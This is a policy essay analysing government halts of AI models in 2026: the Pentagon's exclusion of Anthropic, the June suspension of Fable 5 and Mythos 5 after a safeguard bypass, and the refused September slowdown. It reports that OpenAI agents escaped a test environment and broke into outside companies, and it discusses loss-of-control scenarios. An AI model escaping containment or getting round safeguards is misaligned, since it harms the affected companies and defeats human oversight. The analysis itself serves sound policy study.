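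That may be right, but the update also warned that the guidance could change again depending on how the litigation ended. Judge Lin's injunction against the California measures was in force at the time, so the Air Force may have been cautious about the law. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic's products was absolute.

Contractors also differed in how much they needed Claude. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model. McNamee reported that some defence technology companies had dropped Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement.

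### Signs that it did not

The department went ahead with the exclusion even though officials had expected serious disruption, and even though a war, an injunction and the release of Mythos gave them reasons to reconsider. In May a reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour. "Not at the Department of War", he replied. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that he insisted the designation still applied even after a federal judge had ruled against it.

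The exclusion counts against the strongest version of the argument that governments will not halt a supplier they need. That version depends on officials giving most weight to immediate and certain losses of their own. Hegseth accepted disruption to the department he ran for the sake of something he cared about more, whether that was a principle about military control or, as Judge Lin concluded, punishing a critic.

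A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which reliance leads officials to delay or narrow a sanction. They delayed this sanction by giving the Pentagon six months to comply, and narrowed it by letting the NSA use Mythos.

Rival suppliers made the exclusion much easier to accept. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. In August an official said that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Michael claimed in September that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but he would have struggled to continue the migration if they had failed badly.

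### From a contract exclusion to a safety halt

The department excluded Anthropic because the company wanted to limit what the military could do with AI. In a safety halt, the government would instead be limiting the company. Hegseth's willingness to drop a supplier he thought too cautious shows that he will accept disruption to get more control over AI, but it is therefore poor evidence that he would accept disruption to protect the public from a supplier he thought reckless.

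The exclusion was also a much smaller step than a halt. The department did not claim that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe, so it could keep using the model for months while engineers replaced it. If officials had found Claude dangerous to use in targeting, the same delay would have left the danger in place through the first months of the war.

The case is mildly encouraging for a deployment halt against a single developer. The Pentagon now has several developers' models on its classified networks and has practised moving from one to another. It should therefore have less reason to object if the government withdraws one developer's models, unless that developer has a model like Mythos that no other developer can match.

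Buying from several developers makes it easier for the Pentagon to lose any one of them, but a halt of all the leading developers at once would leave it without a substitute. The Pentagon would then have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, and it might oppose the order altogether. A serious safety problem could well require such a broad order, because companies train their models in similar ways and a flaw in one may appear in the others.

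## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Governments sometimes halt their own developers. On 12 June 2026, a little over three months after the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide. Anthropic was a leading American AI company, the United States was in a race with China, and the order did some harm to the National Security Agency (NSA). The case is evidence that reliance and rivalry do not rule out a halt.

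### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and heard no objection.

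Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the news reached the Treasury. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about other companies' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

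The two sides describe Friday, 12 June, differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei had refused. Amodei had argued that the bypass was narrow, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Whatever the exact timing, the government seems to have made a request before issuing the order, and Anthropic refused it.

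Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

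### What the order stopped

The order restricted only foreigners' use of Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, before Anthropic could find a way to check users' nationality. As a result, it halted deployment for everyone, including Americans.

Officials may not have planned for the order to reach so far, but some had demanded a few hours earlier that Anthropic take the models down altogether, so the result is very unlikely to have dismayed them. Officials also left the order unchanged for two weeks after seeing its effect.

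Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could also continue training, and its American staff could keep working with the two suspended models and build their successors. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom need the models for their work, so the order may have slowed research a little, though nobody presented that as its purpose.

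### Whether the security agencies kept access

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since at least April. A week before the order, the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use Mythos for intelligence, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026).

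The order interrupted at least some of this work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. One said some analysts had been told they would lose access to Mythos. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

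So the security agencies did not keep full access throughout, though the NSA probably kept some access. The public does not know how long the interruption lasted or how much worse the older versions were for the agency's work.

Even a short interruption counts against the argument that officials will not give up a tool they need. If that were right, the immediate and certain loss of the best available model for finding software flaws should have stopped them. One possible explanation is that the Defense Department had no formal chance to object on the NSA's behalf. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter like the one Lutnick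 sent.

The most useful lesson of the June order for anyone designing a halt power may be that an agency that relies on a model is less able to protect it when another department can act alone. It is less clear that the NSA would have objected if asked.

### The exemption and the end of the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but by 16 June talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal.

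On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for these users. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

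The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July. It at first restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations, while it negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

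These are real concessions, but they fall well short of safeguards that nobody can bypass. Either the press accounts overstated what officials wanted, or officials settled for much less than they first demanded.

### National security as a motive to halt

National security is a reason against a halt in both the argument from reliance and the argument from the race, but in June it was also the reason for one. A model that helps the NSA find weaknesses in Chinese networks could help Chinese hackers find them in American networks, so the ability that makes the model worth keeping also makes it frightening in the wrong hands.

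Much of the evidence supports this reading, most strongly a *Washington Post* report, summarised by Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If the report is right, an agency that used Mythos wanted the government to restrict the model. The NSA may have expected to keep its own access, since a rule about foreigners would not obviously affect it.

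The same report describes an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing, but Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* infers that the government was already considering the order and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. It also points out that the *Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, which is a reason for some caution about a story that makes Amazon's role look smaller.

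Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The group might have used the model for hacking or copied its abilities through distillation. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion.

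The incident that set off the order is the weakest part of this reading. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Taking Fable 5 away from Chinese hackers would achieve little if a Chinese model could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

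Officials could reply that the particular flaws did not matter, because if someone could get past the safeguards once, someone else might get much further. Anthropic itself had called the model behind Fable 5's safeguards too dangerous to release without them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national-security threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

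This is a sensible reason to worry, but it needs evidence that a wider bypass was likely, and the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic said no tester had found a method that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and for any results from testing other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Those evaluations and results would be the best evidence of whether the danger alone explains the order.

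The race with China did not prevent the order either. In May, Trump had postponed an executive order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to threaten the American lead. The slimmer version he signed on 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on the country's most capable models. The government's public statements in early June were thus a poor guide to its willingness to halt them.

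Officials could issue the order without giving up the AI race. Keeping a model away from Chinese users, and from anyone who might copy it for them, protects the American lead as long as American developers can keep working. But it also weakens that lead by reducing foreign sales and customers' trust in American suppliers.

### A company already out of favour

Critics suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with Fable 5. The Pentagon was still trying to exclude the company, and Emil Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex". Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaring people about AI to get regulations that suited it. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

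The best evidence for this suspicion is that only Anthropic received such a letter, although GPT-5.5 could do everything Amazon's report had shown. The short notice also fits, because a government that trusted the company would probably have given it more than an afternoon, especially after raising no objection to the release.

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but he would be expected to deny it whether or not there was one. The government's actions before and after the order are better evidence against retaliation. In April Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and Bessent to discuss the government's use of Mythos, and in the following weeks the administration approved most of the new Glasswing members. In June it dropped the controls after 18 days in return for technical work and promises of cooperation. Officials also passed up a good chance to ruin Anthropic,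 which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, which also suggests that the government's worry extended beyond one company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, which would mean that officials were reacting to Anthropic's refusal.

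Distrust can lead an official to halt a company without any desire for revenge. An official who thinks a company has been careless about who gets its model will give less weight to its assurance that a bypass is minor, and may in good faith halt the company on evidence that would not have been enough against a more trusted one. The quarrel over Project Glasswing gave officials a reason for this kind of distrust that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

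If a company on good terms with the administration refused a similar request, the officials' response would settle the matter. If they sent OpenAI or Google the same letter, the suspicion that bad relations drove the order against Anthropic would be much weaker. Until then, it seems likely that bad relations led officials to act on less evidence, and that they would have done little without some fear of the model.

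This limits what the order shows about other companies. A developer that is on good terms with the White House and agrees to small requests might never face a halt, even if its model were more dangerous than Fable 5.

### How far reliance shaped the exemption and the quick end

Reliance did not prevent the order, but it may have helped to shorten it. Two weeks is a very short time to settle a threat to national security, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back were government agencies and companies that run or protect critical infrastructure. The public waited another four days for permission to use Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that losing the models had frustrated companies that defend computer networks, and Axios reported that it had weakened the cyber defences of American allies.

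However, officials concerned only with risk would have granted much the same exemption. A bank or an electricity company that uses Mythos 5 to repair its own software is less likely to misuse it than an anonymous member of the public. Many of the exempted organisations were already in Project Glasswing, so the list may reflect Anthropic's earlier choices as much as the government's needs. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* quotes John Coleman, a lawyer at a free-speech group, who complained that nobody knew how the companies had been picked.

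Officials could have exempted trusted foreign partners on 26 June if they had mainly wanted to restore defences, but they left them out. This also counts against reliance as the explanation and fits better with a fear of foreign access.

Several other pressures could explain why the order ended so soon. Anthropic had fixed the reported problem, and the government had won new promises. A long halt would have been expensive for American business. Axios' *Export ban sounds alarms* (2026) noted that the high valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models around the world, and European politicians were already calling for AI that Washington could not switch off. A customer had sued, on grounds that many lawyers took seriously. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the two weeks of work by saying that it had kept America the global leader in AI while protecting its security.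 That defense is closer to the race argument than to the reliance argument.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle too. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would be wary of shares in a company whose products the government could turn off at will. The power to stop Anthropic's sales gave officials far more influence over the company than the Pentagon's contracts, which were worth too little to give them much.

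Reliance therefore has the weakest support of the three readings. It fits the sequence in which users regained access, but so do the other two. Stronger evidence would be the list of exempted organisations, the date on which the NSA got Mythos 5 back, or a record of security officials asking Lutnick to relent, but none of these is public.

### Rasser's criticism of the process

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the main failure in June was the lack of any trusted, standard way to evaluate a warning about a model and choose a proportionate response. The government had only blunt tools, such as emergency export controls and private pressure, and it used them in ways that outsiders could not follow or predict. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but the criticism does not depend on that. Even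 if the government was right about the danger, it should not have had to take one technology company's word over another's.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of every developer's models by the same process and has its own emergency powers. People often object that companies would capture an AI regulator, but Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is already open to capture, because a private company's untested claim can determine what happens to a competitor's product. Amazon had little to gain from harming Anthropic, since it is an investor, but the next company to call the Treasury might be a direct rival.

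Kessler's testimony partly answers this. He said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But he did not describe what the centre had found about Fable 5 before 12 June. Anthropic reports that the centre later praised both the old safeguards and the new ones. Depending on when the centre reached that view, Lutnick either acted against his own testers or acted before they had finished.

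Anthropic agrees with much of Rasser's criticism. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

A proper process would have drawbacks for people who want halts to happen. The government went from Jassy's warning to a halt in about a day, partly because nobody had to consult the departments that used the model. A review with hearings and written findings would be fairer and less prone to mistakes, but it would also give the Defense Department time to explain what it stood to lose. Rasser's proposal includes emergency powers, which could allow a quick temporary order with a review afterwards, but officials would still have to be willing to issue that order.

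### Why misuse by foreigners is easier to act on

Officials had several advantages in June, including a legal one, that they would lack if they feared a developer was losing control of its own model. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a regulation about the risk that technology will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown. A model that escaped its American developer would not have reached a foreign military, so the same letter would be much harder to justify.

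The evidence was also simple. Amazon could demonstrate the bypass, and a Treasury Secretary who knows little about AI can understand that a safeguard has failed. A warning about loss of control would more likely come from a test in which a model behaved deceptively or resisted shutdown, and experts could argue for months about what the behaviour meant.

Officials could also see how the halt might end. The developer could repair the safeguard, and in the meantime the government could restore access for users it trusted. If the danger is instead the model's own behaviour, the developer may not know how to fix it, and limiting access to trusted users doesn't help much, so officials would be starting a halt without knowing when they could lift it.

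Finally, halting access for foreigners suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Insurance Journal compares the order with chip controls, as part of an effort to preserve American technology for domestic use. A halt over loss of control would require the government to give up the technology at home as well.

The June order mostly fits this explanation. Lutnick used a law about foreigners, exempted trusted Americans first and did not restrict training. But officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the product before they turned to export controls, which may simply have been the quickest legal way to get a general halt. They were also willing to read the law more broadly than the Commerce Department ever had. If they were frightened enough of losing control of a model, they might stretch the law again, perhaps by arguing that China could obtain a model loose on the internet.

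Earlier in June, Senator Jim Banks had written to Bessent, Hegseth and the national cyber director, urging them to consider how to protect model weights from theft. He also warned that systems able to automate AI research might be difficult to keep under human control. The order did almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control, because Anthropic's American staff could keep running the model and train a more capable one. If the model had been uncontrollable, the exemption would have returned it first to the organisations that run the country's critical infrastructure.

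## The refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 and the rival explanations

On 12 September 2026, three months to the day after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day, and President Trump turned them down over the next two days. Companies normally fight limits on their own products, but here they were asking for them, so their resistance cannot explain the government's refusal.

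### The July break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

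The government issued no public order to stop either model. OpenAI took the first steps itself. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Lawmakers called this approach ad hoc, and House members had already responded to the incident with the AI Kill Switch Act.

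The secret measures may have included pressure on OpenAI, but a formal order seems unlikely. When Trump boasted in September that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad things, his only example was Amodei, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026).

In June officials halted two models because researchers had got around a safeguard, but when models broke into real companies in July, officials let the developer deal with it. They could hardly have thought GPT-5.6 too weak to worry about, since, according to Nolan, they had delayed its full release after finding that its capabilities resembled those behind the Anthropic order.

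OpenAI stopped voluntarily, while Anthropic had refused a request. OpenAI also had a better relationship with the administration, and no foreigner had misused its models, so an export-control letter would have been harder to justify. Any of these could explain the difference.

A company can also reach a trigger for pausing without anyone deciding whether it has. OpenAI has promised in its safety policy to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the July agents might have reached that level. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had, and no official had the legal duty to decide.

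### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

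The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

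They wanted the government involved because they believed that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals and, without an outside check, could not prove to them that it had slowed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so the September appeal did not surprise the administration.

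### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more urgent. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of his plan, which had three parts:

1. Leading developers would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
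2. The companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from the United States and other democratic governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and that it may become much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties, which capped missiles without ending deterrence.

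Evaluator access requires no government action, but an agreement among competitors to limit their progress might well break antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked the government for two measures that did not depend on the other companies: an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China, and a national law that required testing of frontier models and let officials block unsafe ones (Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

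On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, had already written that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

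Nobody asked Trump to order a company to stop, though Heck's proposed law would have created a power to do so. His refusal is therefore weaker evidence about halts than a refusal after a failed safety test would have been. A government might reject a general slowdown and still stop a particular model that frightened it, as the Trump administration had done in June.

### How the administration replied

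On 13 September, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about the appeal. He said that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would never occur.

He was blunter the next day, in six social media posts counted by RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, compared it with warnings about climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

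These replies are hard to reconcile. If the danger is a hoax, the government had no reason to boast of stopping Anthropic. Trump may have meant that he believed people could misuse AI, for example to break into computers, but not that AI could escape human control. That reading would also explain the June order.

David Sacks, who had shaped much of the administration's policy, had by then left his post as the White House's AI czar and could not grant or refuse a waiver. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He described Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. He argued that companies already had a selfish reason to be careful because they could be liable if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. *Trump's former AI czar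 tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred such liability to official approvals.

The administration took a similar position. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, and that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers that keep competitors out of a company's market.

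Sacks was right about a company acting alone. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and it needed no permission to do so. But companies that act together take a legal risk. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

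The suit may fail, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against coordination. Without a waiver, a company could slow down without legal risk only if it acted alone, and the July signatories had said that competition made this impossible.

Liability is also a poor substitute for pacing if Amodei's warning is even roughly right. A court can make a developer pay only after the harm has happened, and it can collect no more than the developer has. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion would cover only a small part of several hundred billion dollars in damage.

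Later that month the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. This objection to Amodei's plan is partly fair, because American companies would have begun to slow down before China agreed to anything. It does not apply to Altman's request for international coordination, which would be disarmament by both sides.

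In a statement carried by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the American state legislators who led the writing of three AI safety laws instead urged developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. State legislators aren't responsible for competing with foreign rivals or for spy agencies that would lose a tool, which may have made the request easier for them. But these were already the legislators most worried about AI, so their request is weak evidence that national-security duties explain the difference in positions.

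### The Pentagon's refusal in 2023

The Pentagon had rejected a slowdown before. In March 2023 Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. In May the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, told a conference that some people wanted to take "a knee for six months", and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." He said a pause risked giving up the lead to China or Russia (Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

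Sherman spoke well before the Pentagon used frontier models for classified work or signed contracts with their developers. The department had at least 685 AI projects by early 2021, but many were for tasks such as navigation, targeting and maintenance. It would have lost very little if the leading developers had stopped training for six months. Sherman's answer can therefore be explained by fear of falling behind but not by reliance on frontier companies.

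He also served in the Pentagon under a different president, Joe Biden, whose administration was more willing to regulate AI than Trump's and later that year ordered companies to report their largest training runs. He still gave much the same reply to the idea of a pause as Stanley did in 2026, so that reply does not depend on Trump's opinion of AI risk or on Anthropic's quarrel with Hegseth.

But neither man was deciding anything. The Pentagon has no power to grant an antitrust waiver, and in 2023 nobody in government was close to ordering a pause. A defence official loses nothing by dismissing an idea that has no chance of becoming policy, and might be more careful if the President were undecided.

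### Trump's softer tone in October and November

Trump's position shifted slightly in the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

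The president's task force on superintelligence suggests that he did not believe the danger was entirely invented, although it may have been for show. But he assigned the work to an intelligence official and still offered no waiver or law. After the talks with China in Shenzhen, no one claimed there was an agreement to slow down.

### The rival explanations

Many things besides national security could have led the administration to refuse a slowdown. An explanation is more convincing if it fits the June order as well as the September refusal, since the same President was responsible for both.

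| Explanation | Expected in June | Expected in September | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | An order only if it is aimed at foreigners and spares training | Refusal, but interest in limits on China | The interest in limits on China |
| Reliance on the models | No order, or one that exempts the agencies from the start | Little objection, since finished models stay in use | Both |
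| Free-market conviction | No order | Refusal of a law and a waiver, no objection to voluntary slowing | June, and part of September |
| The economy's exposure to AI | No order, or a short and narrow one | Refusal | Nothing clearly |
| The industry's political spending | No order against a leading developer | Depends on which companies have influence | June |
| Distrust of the companies' motives | An order on thin evidence | Refusal of a waiver | Nothing, but it leaves other refusals unexplained |
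| Disbelief in the risk | No order | Refusal | June, unless the disbelief covers only loss of control |
| Lack of a suitable statute | No order | A request to Congress for new powers | Both |

Two cases are too few to separate eight explanations, several of which were probably true at once. The requests also differed greatly in size. In June the government stopped two models from one company for under three weeks, whereas the September plan would have slowed every leading developer for an indefinite time. Officials who only weighed the drawbacks of each request might have accepted the first and refused the second without changing their minds.

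**Lack of a suitable statute** is the weakest explanation for the refusal. Garekar notes that the government used export-control law in June because Congress had passed no AI safety law. The gap therefore affected the method but did not prevent the halt. In September Trump claimed to have plenty of authority. If he had wanted a law, he could have asked Congress for one. Congress was divided and its leaders had no firm plans, but a president's support might have changed that.

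The administration has a long record of **free-market conviction**. Trump revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight soon after he took office in January 2025, and six months later his AI Action Plan promised less federal scrutiny. In August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state driver-licensing offices known for long queues (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks's objection to bureaucracy would apply even if China had no AI companies.

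But a government with firm free-market principles would not have switched off a product already on sale. The Arms Control Association describes the administration's June directives on AI as a turn from a relatively free hand towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". Free-market conviction also gives no reason to object when companies choose to slow down. Sacks drew that conclusion and said he supported them. Trump did not support them, and he attacked the people calling for a slowdown.

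**The economy's exposure to AI** fits both cases surprisingly well. In July Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that a third of American wealth depended on those shares. RTL Today reported that the alarm in September had already driven stocks down when Trump started posting. His remark about bankruptcy suggests that he had the companies' finances in mind. The brief halt of two models in June threatened the economy much less, though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

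The explanation that the government wanted to protect share prices fits easily because it predicts little. Almost any refusal would protect them, and almost any short halt would do them limited harm. Records of officials discussing the markets when they decided would be better evidence, but nobody has published any. The November elections also gave the president a reason to accept a slowdown, because voters increasingly opposed data centres. A president thinking only of the next seven weeks might have welcomed one that the industry itself had proposed.

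**The industry's political spending** does not easily explain the refusal, because Trump's administration was shutting down AI models in June 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had said in 2024 that they were backing Trump partly because they disliked Biden's technology policies, including those on AI. Masnick and Bode's *marc andreessen* includes Masnick's argument that the investors really wanted access and power.

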